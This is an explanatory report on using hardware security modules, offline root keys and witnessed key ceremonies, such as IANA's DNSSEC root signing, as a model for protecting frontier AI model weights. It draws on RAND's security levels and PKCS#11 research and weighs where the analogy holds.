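# Offline root keys and hardware security modules as a model for protecting AI model weights

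## Root keys, model weights and the proposal to guard them alike

Certificate authorities vouch for the identity of websites. Each depends on a very valuable secret, its root key. Standard practice is to keep the key in a tamper-resistant device called a hardware security module (HSM), usually with no network connection, and staff use it rarely and in front of witnesses. Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable models of their day, also have a valuable secret in the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training. In 2024 the research organisation RAND proposed building devices like HSMs to protect weights, and cited certificate authorities' root keys as a precedent. Whether the precedent holds depends largely on what each secret is used for.

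### What a root key does

When a browser requests a page from a bank's website, anyone who controls a router along the way could in principle send the reply. The bank proves its identity with a pair of numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a matching public key that it gives to everyone. The bank's server uses the private key to compute a digital signature on a message. Anyone can check the signature against the public key, but it can't feasibly be produced without the private key.

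In RSA, an old signature scheme still in wide use, the public key is a pair of numbers *n* and *e*, and the private key is a number *d*. To sign a message *m*, the server reduces it to a short fingerprint H(*m*) and (leaving out some padding) computes

*s* = H(*m*)^*d* mod *n*.

The browser then checks that *s*^*e* mod *n* equals H(*m*). The signature reveals nothing useful about *d*, so the server can sign millions of messages while keeping *d* secret.

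This shows that the server holds a particular private key. To show that the key belongs to the bank, the server also sends a certificate, a small file that contains the bank's domain name, the bank's public key, and a certificate authority's signature over both. The authority normally signs with a subordinate key, which has its own certificate signed with the root key. The root's public key is on a list that came with the browser or the operating system. If every signature is valid and the domain name matches, the browser loads the page. The root's private key is not needed for any of this, because the authority already used it to sign the subordinate key's certificate, perhaps years earlier.

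Someone who steals a root's private key can sign a certificate that pairs any domain name with their own public key, and the signature will verify in every browser that trusts the root. Some browsers also require the certificate to appear in a public log, which leaves a trace but does not stop a thief who is willing to be noticed. The thief must still get between the victim and the real site, for instance by running a Wi-Fi network or pressuring an internet provider. They can then pose as the site, such as a bank, and collect passwords. They do not get the bank's own private key, which the certificate authority never had. Browser makers can end the abuse by removing the root from their trusted lists, but this also breaks every legitimate certificate that depends on it.

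### What a copy of the weights gives a thief

A language model consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that sets the order of the arithmetic. Running the trained model to get an output is called inference. The program turns the user's text into numbers, multiplies them by the weights layer by layer, and computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It picks one, appends it to the text and starts again. The chips that do this work, called accelerators, are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), and they need the weights in their own memory during inference.

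*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) gives the standard account of why a thief would want an AI company's weights more than anything else it has. Training takes data, algorithmic know-how and enormous amounts of computing. RAND cites an estimate of thousands of GPU-years for GPT-4, and reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the weights skips all of that and needs only computing power for inference, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, and the architecture, the layout into which the numbers fit. The architecture is a small piece of information that many engineers know and that a thief might work out from the weights anyway. The figures are from 2024 and describe models now well behind the frontier, but the large gap between the cost of training a model and the cost of running it makes copying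 attractive.

The developer also cannot supervise a stolen copy, because filters, logs and account suspensions work only on the developer's own servers. RAND counted one known case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

The stakes are higher in a more recent paper, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from a non-profit task force that works with security staff from the large AI labs. It considers a lab that is close to automating its own research. The value of such a lab's best model would come increasingly from the research it does inside the company, and less from selling its answers to customers. A state that copied the model could use it and would also have the means to make the next one.

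Research ideas are hard to lock away because, as RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out, they are spread over source code, documents, conversations and people's heads, and a glance at a screen can be enough to pass some of them on. Weights, by contrast, form a single digital artifact, and most people who use a model never need to read them. A customer wants the answer, much as a website operator wants the signature, and neither output has to include the secret that produced it. This similarity is perhaps the best reason to think that a device made for keys could be a pattern for protecting weights.

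### Security levels and the attackers behind them

How much protection the weights need depends on who is trying to take them. RAND sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and defined a security level (SL) for each. Each level has a benchmark, which is a list of the minimum measures a system at that level would have. The levels are cumulative, so an SL3 system also has everything in SL1 and SL2.

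| Level | Attackers it answers to | Examples of what the benchmark asks for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs: hobbyist hackers, untargeted mass attacks | Access control, an access log, best-effort encryption |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts | Weights on servers only, encryption in storage, keys in a key management system |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist organisations, industrial spies, company insiders | Access only through interfaces that make copying hard; approval by several people for each full copy |
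| SL4 | Standard operations of leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Physically separate storage, a hardware limit on outgoing data, processing in hardware-isolated areas |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network, or HSM-like devices that contain the weights |

The last two rows differ in how much effort the attacker makes. The institutions behind SL4 attacks can mount such operations more than a hundred times a year, whereas SL5 concerns the few operations to which a leading state gives top priority. Thiergart and colleagues describe the SL5 attacker as the equivalent of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public, working for years with state infrastructure and a budget of up to $1 billion.

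To decide which security level each measure belongs to, RAND listed 38 ways of stealing weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-in, and asked experts to rate how feasible each was for each class of attacker on a scale of 1 to 5. A measure against a given attack is introduced at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for that attack, with adjustments after further rounds of consultation. The benchmarks therefore rest on expert opinion. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but were much more divided on the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND also words its claim for SL5 more cautiously than its claim for SL4. An SL4 system "can likely" thwart most of its attackers' standard operations, while an SL5 system "could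 plausibly be claimed" to thwart most top-priority ones.

### RAND's case for HSM-like devices

RAND's SL5 benchmark, which makes the comparison with certificate authorities, allows two ways of storing weights. One is a completely isolated network, from which information leaves rarely, in small amounts and only after several people have approved it. This may suit training and some research, but not a model that has to answer the public all day. The other, proposed for such models, is to use "hardware security module (HSM)-like devices" with an interface specialised for machine learning.

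Under the proposal, the weights themselves, and not just a decryption key, would exist only inside the device's protected area. The device would perform inference and a restricted kind of fine-tuning (further training on new examples) but would have no function for outputting the weights. The hardware would enforce these limits, so security would not depend on checking the software's signature alone, and a tamper-proof enclosure would surround the device. RAND asked for the enclosure to meet "FIPS 140-3 Security Level 6", which must be a mistake, since that American standard for cryptographic devices stops at level 4. RAND expected every production deployment to run on such devices, with many for each model.

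RAND called the approach "far more robust" than the others in its report for several reasons. The device gives an attacker much less to probe. No person or group, however senior, can do anything with the weights beyond the few operations the designers allowed. Physical attacks are harder, and administrators have fewer settings to get wrong. But the device cannot stop abuse of the permitted operations. Someone who can query the model can still collect its answers and, for example, train another model on them.

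As evidence, one sentence in an appendix to RAND's report pointed to past cases of extremely sensitive digital information that services need at scale, with the private keys of root certificate authorities as the example. The example is slightly off. A root key is extremely sensitive, but it signs only a few subordinate certificates and is then returned to a safe, while subordinate keys in online HSMs do the daily signing at scale. A model that answers users around the clock is used much more like a subordinate key, but its value is much more like a root key's. The precedent therefore supports a narrower claim than RAND's sentence suggests. It shows that HSMs have guarded small secrets well, including some in constant use and some that were extremely valuable.

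RAND knew of no existing implementation of the device and left several design questions open, including how to copy weights from one device to another when demand rises, how to keep many chips synchronized during training, and how to prevent an attacker from reconstructing weights from the results. It concluded that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible" and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community.

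Two years later, assessments are only slightly more optimistic. Sella Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, later wrote that no existing facility or plan could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the most capable states. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo wants the US government to fund small inference-only pilot sites before anything full-sized. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* is more hopeful. It says operators can build such centres now from proven technology, but with fixed software, limited connectivity and restricted physical access, which limits them to uses such as national security and emergency response. The task force behind the 2026 draft standard is aiming for 2028 or 2029. According to its draft, accelerators still need tamper protection around the cores and memory where they process unencrypted data.

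### What the security agencies recommend

Government advice from 2024 also mentions HSMs, but mostly in a smaller role. Seven agencies from five countries, including America's National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), wrote NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) for organisations that run models built by others. In its announcement, NSA (2024) singled out owners of national security systems and defence companies. The advice is not meant for a frontier lab protecting its own best model, though little of the advice on storage depends on who trained the model.

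They tell operators to encrypt stored weights, outputs and logs and to keep the encryption keys in an HSM, which releases or applies them on demand. They want an encrypted copy of each model release kept in a tamper-proof archive, with the keys in a vault or HSM elsewhere, so that an intruder who reaches one location does not find both. They recommend limiting access to the weights to a few privileged users working under two-person control. They also want operators to "aggressively isolate weight storage", for example in a protected storage vault, a separate and highly restricted network zone, or an HSM.

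That last example is more naturally read as another case where the HSM holds the key and the encrypted weights are stored outside it. It could also mean putting the weights themselves into an HSM, as RAND proposes, but the agencies do not explain how terabytes of numbers would fit into a device built for keys. An organisation can already keep the key in an HSM using commercially available equipment. This protects the weights only until the model is run, when they have to be decrypted and loaded into an accelerator's memory. RAND's device is meant to protect them then as well, but nobody had built one when RAND proposed it.

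Both documents mainly borrow one thing from certificate authorities: a device that uses a secret and never releases it. The authorities also protect root keys in other ways. A root key is rarely used, so its device can stay switched off and disconnected from any network most of the time. Several people must be present to unlock the key, so no single employee can misuse it unnoticed. Subordinate keys take on the exposure of daily work, and the authority can revoke one and certify another without changing the root key. RAND's benchmarks include similar measures for some of this. At SL3, several people, including a senior executive, must approve each full copy of the weights, and at SL5 nobody may work with the system alone. It is much harder to find anything in the benchmarks that could serve as a subordinate key.

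## How a hardware security module holds and uses a key

An HSM is a small computer in a tamper-resistant casing, with a fixed set of commands for making and using keys. One current model, Entrust's nShield 5s, is a circuit board that plugs into a server, and its intended customers include certificate authorities. How well the design would work for model weights depends on how much of the protection comes from the casing and how much from the kind of secret inside.

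### One key from generation to erasure

Suppose a certificate authority needs a new signing key. Its server, known as the host, sends the module a command to generate one and lists the operations the key should allow. The module produces its own random bits. According to Entrust's *nShield 5s Hardware Security Module FIPS 140-3 Non-Proprietary Security Policy* (2026), a generator built on the SHA-256 hash function takes in 256 unpredictable bits and stretches them into a longer sequence. For a key on P-256, a widely used elliptic curve, the module draws a 256-bit number from this sequence, and draws again if the number falls outside the allowed range. The result is the private key, *d*, which takes up 32 bytes. The module then computes the public key

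*Q* = *dG*,

where *G* is a fixed, public point on the curve and *dG* means *G* added to itself *d* times under the curve's own rule for addition. Going from *d* to *Q* is quick, but nobody knows a feasible way back with existing computers.

If the random source is poor, an attacker may be able to guess its bits and compute *d* without touching the device. Manufacturers therefore take care over this source. Thales' *Luna 8 Network HSM*, the product brief for a competing model, lists two onboard sources of randomness, one of which uses quantum effects.

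The host receives the public key and a handle, a reference number that identifies the key in later commands. The private key stays in the module with its permissions. Many devices follow PKCS#11, a standard command interface. *Attacking and Fixing PKCS#11 Security Tokens with Tookan* (Steel, 2011) explains that attributes stored with each PKCS#11 key control its use. One attribute forbids the device to reveal the key in readable form. Another forbids it to release the key at all, even encrypted. People loosely call both kinds of key "non-exportable". The nShield's certified configuration enforces at least the weaker rule, since it blocks the import and export of private keys in plaintext.

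To get a certificate signed, the host typically sends the handle and the certificate's fingerprint *h*, another 32 bytes. The module checks that the key's permissions allow signing, picks a fresh secret random number *k*, and computes

*r* = the horizontal coordinate of *kG*, mod *n*

*s* = *k*⁻¹(*h* + *rd*) mod *n*,

where *n* is a fixed 256-bit prime that belongs to the curve. The signature is the pair (*r*, *s*), 64 bytes in all, and nothing else leaves the module. A browser can check it with the public key alone. It computes *s*⁻¹(*hG* + *rQ*), which comes to *kG* if the signature is genuine, and compares the horizontal coordinate with *r*.

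The authority also needs a backup of the key, since the module might break or erase its contents after a false alarm. sec-certs' *nShield 5s Hardware Security Module*, an entry in a public database of security certificates, lists a command that produces a "key blob", an encrypted package containing the key. The host can store the blob on an ordinary disk but can't read it. A second module can open the blob if it holds the right wrapping key, a key for encrypting other keys. Thales' *Luna Network HSM 7* describes a dedicated backup HSM to which the first device copies its keys, and Thales' *FIPS 140-3 Certification* lists a security certificate for the backup device too. A "non-exportable" key may therefore exist in several places. Each copy is only as safe as the wrapping key and the procedure for loading that key into a new module.

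An nShield operator can clear all keys from working memory with one command and return the card to its factory state with another. Many HSMs also erase keys automatically when sensors detect someone opening the casing. Erasure can be almost immediate because the module only has to wipe a few short keys, including the wrapping key, without which the encrypted blobs are useless.

### What FIPS 140-3 Levels 3 and 4 require

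Few buyers can test a casing themselves, so most rely on certificates. In North America these are usually for FIPS 140-3, the American standard that RAND cited. The standard's text, NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), leaves most of the detail of its four levels to an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790. The manufacturer has an accredited laboratory test the product, and a programme run jointly by NIST and its Canadian counterpart reviews the results before issuing a certificate.

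The physical requirements become stricter with each level, according to a table from the testing company atsec (2019). Level 1 requires only production-grade components, and Level 2 adds an opaque cover that shows signs of tampering. At Level 3, the module needs a strong enclosure or coating, protection against direct probing, and circuits that erase the unencrypted keys when any cover or door is opened. Extreme voltages and temperatures can make chips malfunction and expose secrets. The manufacturer of a Level 3 module can either build in protection against these conditions or show through testing that the module stays safe.

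Level 4 extends tamper detection to an envelope around the entire module, so drilling through the back should trigger erasure just as opening a lid would. The module must have built-in protection against extreme conditions, and testing is no longer accepted as a substitute. It must also resist fault injection, in which an attacker disturbs a calculation and learns something from the faulty result. According to Corsec's *FIPS 140-3*, operators must also identify themselves individually with more than one factor, such as a card and a PIN. Level 4 suits devices in places without physical protection, but most certified HSMs are at Level 3.

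The nShield is also certified at Level 3. Its protected boundary is a heat sink and a block of hard potting material around the board. It has no lid to open, so the rule about covers and doors barely applies. A Level 3 certificate alone therefore does not mean that a card will erase its keys when someone drills into it.

The nShield's 2026 certificate also marks "non-invasive security" as not applicable, as did NIST's *Certificate #4765*, issued for the same product in 2024. The term covers attacks that measure a device from outside, for instance by recording its power consumption while it computes, so the validation is not evidence that the nShield resists them. NIST warns that conformance is not enough to ensure that a particular module is secure.

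For model weights, the standard's most important limitation is probably the kind of attacker it was written to address. It covers sensitive but unclassified information, and its example adversaries are hackers, political activists and economic competitors. It describes the main goal of a security system as making an attack cost more than the attacker could gain. The states behind SL5 attacks would spend a great deal to get a frontier model, so even a Level 4 certificate would be weak evidence of protection against them.

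### Size, power and speed

According to Entrust's 2026 data sheet, the nShield 5s measures 167.7 by 68.9 millimetres, weighs 270 grams and draws 25 watts. By the manufacturer's own measurements, the fastest version produces up to 21,826 signatures a second with P-256 keys or 13,614 with 2,048-bit RSA keys, while the cheapest produces 2,085 and 670 respectively. Customers can upgrade to a faster version by buying a software licence.

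Rival products are broadly similar. Thales' Luna 7 is a full rack appliance but signs at about the same rate as the Entrust card. Tom's Hardware's *Marvell Unveils LiquidSecurity 2 HSM* describes a faster card for large data centres.

| Device | Form | Power | P-256 operations per second, fastest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrust nShield 5s | Plug-in card, 270 g | 25 W | 21,826 |
| Thales Luna 7 | Rack appliance, 12.7 kg | 84 W typical | 22,000 |
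| Marvell LiquidSecurity 2 | Plug-in card | 35–50 W | 100,000 |

Hardware security modules tend to have less memory than other computers. The largest Luna 7 has 64 megabytes. Its successor, the Luna 8, offers up to 4,096 megabytes of key storage, but its FIPS certification was still in progress in July 2026. The Luna 8 typically draws about 135 watts with one cryptographic module installed.

### Why so small a device is enough

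A P-256 private key is 32 bytes long, so a manufacturer can keep it in a single chip, encase the chip in resin and design the module to erase the key before an intruder gets through. Signing takes only arithmetic on 256-bit numbers, which an embedded processor can do without producing much heat. AI accelerators are harder to protect from tampering because they need far more power and cooling.

The module's work also hardly changes from year to year. A certificate authority needs its module to generate keys, sign with them, back them up and erase them. None of these jobs requires a command that displays the private key, so the manufacturer can leave it out. A laboratory can test a particular version of the hardware and firmware, and customers can keep using that version for years.

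Keeping the key inside the module would not help if its signatures revealed the key. Cryptographers therefore define the security of a signature scheme against an attacker who can choose as many messages as is practical and see a valid signature on each. They call the scheme secure if this attacker still has only a negligible chance of producing a valid signature on any other message. A scheme that meets this definition also keeps the private key hidden, because anyone who worked out the key could sign any message.

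P-256 signatures are thought to meet this standard, provided that *k* is always fresh and secret. Someone who knew *k* could rearrange the formula for *s* to find *d*. In principle, *r* narrows *k* down to very few possibilities, but finding them means working backwards from *kG*, which is as hard as working backwards from the public key. If the module used the same *k* for two different messages, an observer would have two equations with two unknowns, *k* and *d*, and could solve them with school algebra. The module therefore needs a good source of randomness every time it signs.

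RAND's proposed inference device has no comparable guarantee that its outputs keep the weights hidden.

### Flaws in the command interface

A certificate authority needs only a few commands, but a general-purpose HSM serves many customers and offers many more. The list of approved commands in Entrust's security policy is more than twenty pages long. A sequence of commands can reveal a key even when each command is harmless by itself.

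Researchers have studied this problem most closely in PKCS#11. *Formal Analysis of Key Integrity in PKCS#11* (Falcone and Focardi, 2010) describes it as an interface for HSMs, smart cards and USB tokens. *Fixing PKCS#11 by key-diversification* (Centenaro and Focardi) traces the weakness to the standard's failure to limit the roles a key can take, so one key can end up with roles that are safe separately but dangerous together. Falcone and Focardi also looked at attackers who overwrite a stored key, which might deceive honest users even if the attacker never reads a key.

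Early work on PKCS#11 analysed a mathematical model of the standard. Researchers had to test by hand whether a theoretical attack worked on a real product (Bortolozzo, Marchetto and colleagues, *Secure your PKCS#11 token against API attacks!*). A tool called Tookan automated this testing, and *Attacking and Fixing PKCS#11 Security Tokens* (Focardi, 2010) reports the results for 17 commercial tokens. Nine were vulnerable, and the eight that resisted attack had severely restricted functionality.

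Some failures came from devices that broke the standard. Ca' Foscari University in Venice lists categories of flaw alongside the results, and one is letting a user read keys marked as unextractable, which the standard forbids. The devices were small tokens tested more than fifteen years ago, so nine out of 17 is not an estimate of the failure rate among today's HSMs. The results do show that marking a key "non-exportable" protects it only if the device's software enforces the restriction.

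A full-sized HSM has had a similar flaw. In 2001 Michael Bond and Richard Clayton of the University of Cambridge showed that an insider with certain permissions could extract keys from the IBM 4758, a card whose hardware was certified at the highest level of an earlier FIPS standard. The weakness was in the card's commands, so the attack did not require breaching the casing. IBM corrected the software.

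The usual remedy is to restrict each key to compatible roles. Focardi described a secure configuration that does this without adding new cryptographic mechanisms to PKCS#11, and tested it on a software simulator of a token. A device built for inference could start with far fewer commands. But several of the PKCS#11 flaws involved commands that export keys in encrypted form, and an inference device would need similar commands to send weights to another device.

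### Stealing a key and misusing it

Even a flawless HSM carries out permitted commands from anyone with the right credentials. The security engineer Ryan Hurst makes this point in Unmitigated Risk's *HSMs Largely Protect Keys from Theft Rather Than Abuse*. Programs that use an HSM log in with passwords or access tokens, which are often stored in ordinary files on the host and rarely change. An intruder who takes over the host or copies the credentials can request signatures, much as intruders did at the Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar in 2011. Copied credentials also work from any other machine that can reach the HSM over the network.

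At its rated speed, the fastest nShield could produce more than a million signatures a minute for an intruder. Hurst adds that the module has no information about which program is calling it or why, so its logs often lack the detail that investigators need. Cloud services have also weakened some older safeguards. HSMs once needed an operator with a smart card and PIN to restart them after a power failure, but many can now unlock themselves.

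Preventing key theft is still very valuable. An intruder who can only request signatures loses that ability when the operator changes the credentials or disconnects the host. The operator then has to find and revoke what the intruder signed, but can usually keep the module. But an intruder with a copy of the key can keep signing indefinitely on their own computer, without being logged. Hurst accepts this, and names root keys as a good use for HSMs because these keys remain in use for many years and outlast the employees who look after them.

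He also concedes that an HSM can do more to prevent misuse if it runs suitable code. A company can write a program that runs inside the module and applies the company's rules before using the key. The program might require a quorum, cap the number of signatures per hour, or refuse requests outside working hours. It can also compose the message itself, so the host cannot submit an arbitrary fingerprint for signing. Apple uses code inside HSMs to help iPhone users recover their accounts while limiting what Apple staff could do. Both Entrust and Thales let customers run their own code inside the protected boundary, and Thales' devices can require several people to authorise an action.

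How much these rules help depends on how often the key is used. A quorum suits a root key that signs a few times a year, because its members can read each request before they approve it, but people can't review thousands of requests a second. A rate limit still caps the damage at that volume, but it doesn't distinguish legitimate requests from malicious ones. A content rule works only if the module can recognise a bad request from the data it receives. For example, the module can refuse to sign a certificate for a forbidden domain, but it can't verify that the applicant owns a permitted one unless it also receives proof of ownership that the host could not have forged.

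Logs help with the clean-up as long as the intruder cannot alter them. On the nShield, the administrator role that can read the system log can also clear it, so an operator who wants a reliable record should copy each log entry immediately to a machine that this administrator does not control.

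## Offline root keys, online subordinate keys and witnessed ceremonies

An HSM can't stop an intruder with valid credentials from requesting signatures, so certificate authorities also limit when their most valuable key, the root key, can be used. Staff keep the HSM that holds it switched off except during short sessions called key ceremonies, in which they follow a script in front of witnesses.

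### How the hierarchy works

The authority generates a root key inside an HSM with no network connection. The HSM then signs a certificate for the key, using the key itself. This proves very little, since anyone can make a self-signed certificate. The trust comes from the makers of browsers and operating systems, who review the authority and then send its root certificate to their users in a software update. A new root can take years to reach nearly every device.

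Staff then generate a subordinate key in another HSM, which will stay online. They carry the subordinate's public key to the root's machine, typically on removable media. The root signs a certificate that contains this public key, an expiry date, and permission for the subordinate to issue certificates. Staff take the signed certificate away, switch off the root's HSM and lock it up. They often certify several subordinates in one session so the authority can spread its customers across them.

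If an intruder copies a subordinate key, the staff add its certificate to a revocation list, a file with the serial numbers of certificates that browsers should no longer accept. They switch the root back on to sign the list and to certify a new subordinate key, which they use to issue replacement certificates to the affected websites. Users keep the same root certificate on their devices.

A thief with a stolen subordinate key can do nearly as much immediate harm as one with a stolen root key. The thief can sign a certificate for any website, unless the root has restricted the subordinate to certain domains. Recovery is much easier when the stolen key is a subordinate, because the authority can replace it with two signatures from the root. Only browser and operating-system makers can replace a root, and they have to reach every device.

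Even replacing a subordinate can be disruptive. Revoking it invalidates every certificate it signed, legitimate or fraudulent, so every website that depended on it needs a new certificate. Revocation also works only in browsers that have received notice of it. Many browsers don't check the authority's list each time they load a page, so the major browser makers collect revocations of subordinates and send them out with their own updates.

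### What the CA/Browser Forum requires

Certificate authorities and browser makers agree on minimum standards through the CA/Browser Forum, and browser makers can stop trusting an authority that breaks them. The main document, *Baseline Requirements for the Issuance and Management of Publicly-Trusted TLS Server Certificates* (2026), lets a root key sign only a few kinds of certificate, mostly its own and those of subordinates, and not those of ordinary websites. An authorised person must also give a direct command for each certificate the root signs, so an automated system can't obtain one by itself.

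If a subordinate's key is compromised, the authority must revoke the subordinate's certificate within seven days and then publish an updated revocation list within 24 hours. It must also publish a new list at least once a year even if nothing has changed, so staff have to take an otherwise idle root key out of storage at least that often.

Root and subordinate keys both need a hardware security module certified to at least Level 3 of the FIPS standards, or to an equivalent level under another scheme. Backing up or restoring a key takes at least two people in trusted roles.

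The section *CA Key Pair Generation* requires the authority to prepare and follow a script for the ceremony that generates a new root key, or a key for a subordinate that an outside company will run. A qualified auditor must witness the ceremony, or the authority must record all of it on video. The auditor then writes a report on whether the authority followed its procedure and kept the key confidential and intact. If the authority or an affiliate will run the subordinate, the script and the auditor are only recommended.

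In its separate rules on network security, the CA/Browser Forum (2025) defines an air-gapped system as "physically and logically separated, disconnected, and isolated from all other Systems". The rules cover root systems that are "Air-Gapped and otherwise", so an authority does not necessarily have to isolate its root this completely. In an older version, the Forum told authorities to keep root systems in a high-security zone and either offline or air-gapped.

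### A signing ceremony for the DNS root

Certificate authorities publish little about their ceremonies. The best-documented example comes from the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns names such as example.org into network addresses. The DNSSEC extension adds signatures to the answers so that resolvers, the servers that look up names for users, can detect forged answers. The chain of signatures starts at the root zone, the list of top-level domains such as .org and .nl.

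The DNS root has two kinds of key. The key signing key (KSK) is the root key, and resolvers have its public half built in. The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), part of the non-profit ICANN, keeps the private half offline. The company Verisign holds the zone signing key (ZSK), which serves as the subordinate key and signs the contents of the root zone online. Resolvers accept the ZSK because the KSK has signed a list of public keys that includes it.

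IANA keeps the KSK at two sites, in Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, California. Each has everything needed to use the key. IANA numbers the layers of protection as tiers, and slides by Ondřej Filip show the inner ones: the ceremony room is tier 4, the safe room is tier 5, the safes are tier 6, and the deposit boxes inside one of the safes are tier 7.

Under normal procedures, no single group can get through all of these layers. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) gives separate roles to the administrator who leads the ceremony, the controllers who open the safes, and the internal and external witnesses. The smartcards that activate the HSM are in the deposit boxes. Each site has seven crypto officers, volunteers from the internet community who hold the keys to those boxes. According to IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), three of the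 seven must take part to activate the HSM, and none may be affiliated with ICANN or Verisign. The three who take part must stay while the HSM is active.

The same policy sets the PIN for every smartcard to 11223344 and publishes it. This avoids the risk that an officer forgets a PIN between ceremonies. But the PIN adds no secrecy, so protection depends on controlling the cards, which makes the boxes, the seals and the people watching them more important.

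The ceremony of 12 August 2026 in El Segundo was fairly typical. It was scheduled for 1 p.m. to 5 p.m., with the next day in reserve. IANA published the script in advance and broadcast the session live. Afterwards, as IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* shows, it posted an annotated copy of the script, footage from three cameras, and logs from the signing computer and the HSM. It also posted the signing computer's operating system with a cryptographic fingerprint, so outsiders can check that they have the same software. A few members of the public can attend each ceremony in person.

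The main steps are as follows:

1. A month or two beforehand, Verisign sends IANA a file with the public keys it wants signed for the next quarter.
2. At the ceremony, staff take the HSM and signing computer out of the safe and check the numbered, tamper-evident bags that contain them.
3. The crypto officers retrieve their smartcards, and at least three insert them in the HSM.
4. The participants confirm that the file really came from Verisign, either through cryptographic proof linked to the previous set of keys or through a recognised Verisign representative.
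5. The HSM signs the key sets. Staff switch it off and put everything back under seal.

Signing is a small part of the session. According to the log file names, the first signing run at the August ceremony started about two hours after the scheduled beginning, and three more started within the next 16 minutes. IANA needed four runs because it was due to replace the KSK in October. One run prepared signatures for going ahead with the replacement, another for keeping the old key, and two for backing out, so that IANA could change its plans without calling everyone back.

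### How one afternoon covers three months

The KSK signs the ZSK for a fixed period, during which Verisign can use the ZSK to sign any number of changes to the root zone without a new KSK signature. *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (CircleID, 2023) explains that the file Verisign sends divides the quarter into nine ten-day slots, with a longer final slot in some quarters. The KSK signs a set of public keys for each slot.

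Under IANA's policy, a signature is valid for at most 21 days. A signature that starts with its ten-day slot can therefore remain valid for up to 11 days after the slot ends, which leaves some time to fix a problem with the next set. No signature may expire more than 180 days after the ceremony, except under disaster procedures.

These limits also contain the damage from a theft. An intruder with the ZSK's private key could forge the contents of the root zone, but resolvers would accept the forgeries only while the intruder also had a valid KSK signature covering that ZSK. Once the last such signature expired, the stolen key would be useless even if nobody had noticed the theft. Waiting for expiry is slower than revoking a key, but it doesn't depend on a warning reaching every resolver. The protection relies on IANA issuing signatures in small batches. Approving a ZSK for ten years at once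 would reduce the number of ceremonies but would make a stolen ZSK useful for ten years.

IANA also guards against losing the KSK by making encrypted backups for both sites, on smartcards or in backup HSMs depending on the make of the main device. If staff lose track of a backup on its way to a site, they must treat the new key as compromised and never put it into service.

For the wrapping key that protects the backups, IANA uses secret sharing. Seven other volunteers each hold a share, and any five can reconstruct the key. The policy does not name the scheme, but the standard one, which Adi Shamir published in 1979, works as follows. To share a secret number *K*, choose a large prime *p* and four random numbers *a*₁ to *a*₄, and define

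*f*(*x*) = *K* + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + *a*₃*x*³ + *a*₄*x*⁴ mod *p*.

The first volunteer receives *f*(1), the second *f*(2), and so on. Five points determine a polynomial of this degree, so any five volunteers can work out *f* and calculate *f*(0), which is *K*. Exactly one such polynomial fits any four of these points for each possible value of *K*, so four volunteers together learn nothing about *K*.

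The shares and smartcards don't make theft impossible. People who controlled the building and had enough time could break into the safes and deposit boxes. Under the policy, "undetected theft, tampering, or unauthorized use" of the key is completely unacceptable, and many of its measures are meant to detect such acts. Cameras, numbered seals and outside witnesses make it difficult to break in secretly. IANA (2026) reported that the KSK had passed its sixteenth consecutive audit without exceptions. The audits are good evidence that staff follow the procedures, but they don't show how well the facilities would withstand a determined state.

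### What the arrangement costs

IANA usually holds four ceremonies a year. According to Filip's slides, one in May 2022 involved 14 people, took six hours and had a 54-page script. IANA must also maintain duplicate equipment at both sites and replace volunteers who leave. This work is manageable for a key that signs a few files each quarter, but it would be impractical for a key used to approve something every minute.

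Strong physical protection can also lock out the owner. On 11 February 2020, the day before a ceremony in El Segundo, staff doing routine maintenance found a fault that cut off access to one of the safes (Davies, 2020, *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40*). Kim Davies, who ran IANA, postponed the ceremony and considered moving it to Culpeper. A locksmith then spent two full working days drilling out the lock (The Register, 2020). It was the first delay in ten years of ceremonies. On 15 February the safe was open, and the ceremony began around midnight UTC.

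The fault caused no interruption to the DNS because the previous ceremony had already produced signatures up to the end of March. IANA also had the second site. But the safe resisted a skilled locksmith, working openly, for only about two days. That may be long enough if guards respond to an alarm within minutes, though it would be of little use against an attacker who controlled the site.

Two months later the pandemic caused another problem, because crypto officers could not travel. Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020) describes how four of them sent their deposit-box keys to IANA, whose staff stood in for them. This weakened the separation between staff and outsiders that the quorum was meant to guarantee. To avoid repeating this arrangement soon, IANA signed nine months' worth of keys in one session and another nine months' worth at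 the next. IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies* lists only those two ceremonies between April 2020 and October 2021.

For such long batches, IANA's policy is to hold back the later signatures and give them to Verisign only when they are within 180 days of expiring. A thief who broke into Verisign would then not find all nine months of signatures there, but IANA has to store the withheld signatures securely.

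Replacing the KSK takes more work than any other operation. Every resolver that checks signatures needs the new public key, whereas IANA can approve new ZSKs each quarter without resolver operators doing anything. IANA had replaced the KSK only once, in October 2018, before starting again in the 2020s.

ICANN blames the pandemic and a change of HSMs for delays to the second replacement. IANA generated a new KSK in April 2023, but it never entered service. The move to new HSMs required another key, which IANA generated in April 2024. Under the current policy, the older type of device needs the highest FIPS rating, Level 4, while Level 3 is enough for devices certified under the newer FIPS 140-3. Much of the security evidently comes from the walls, safes and people around the device.

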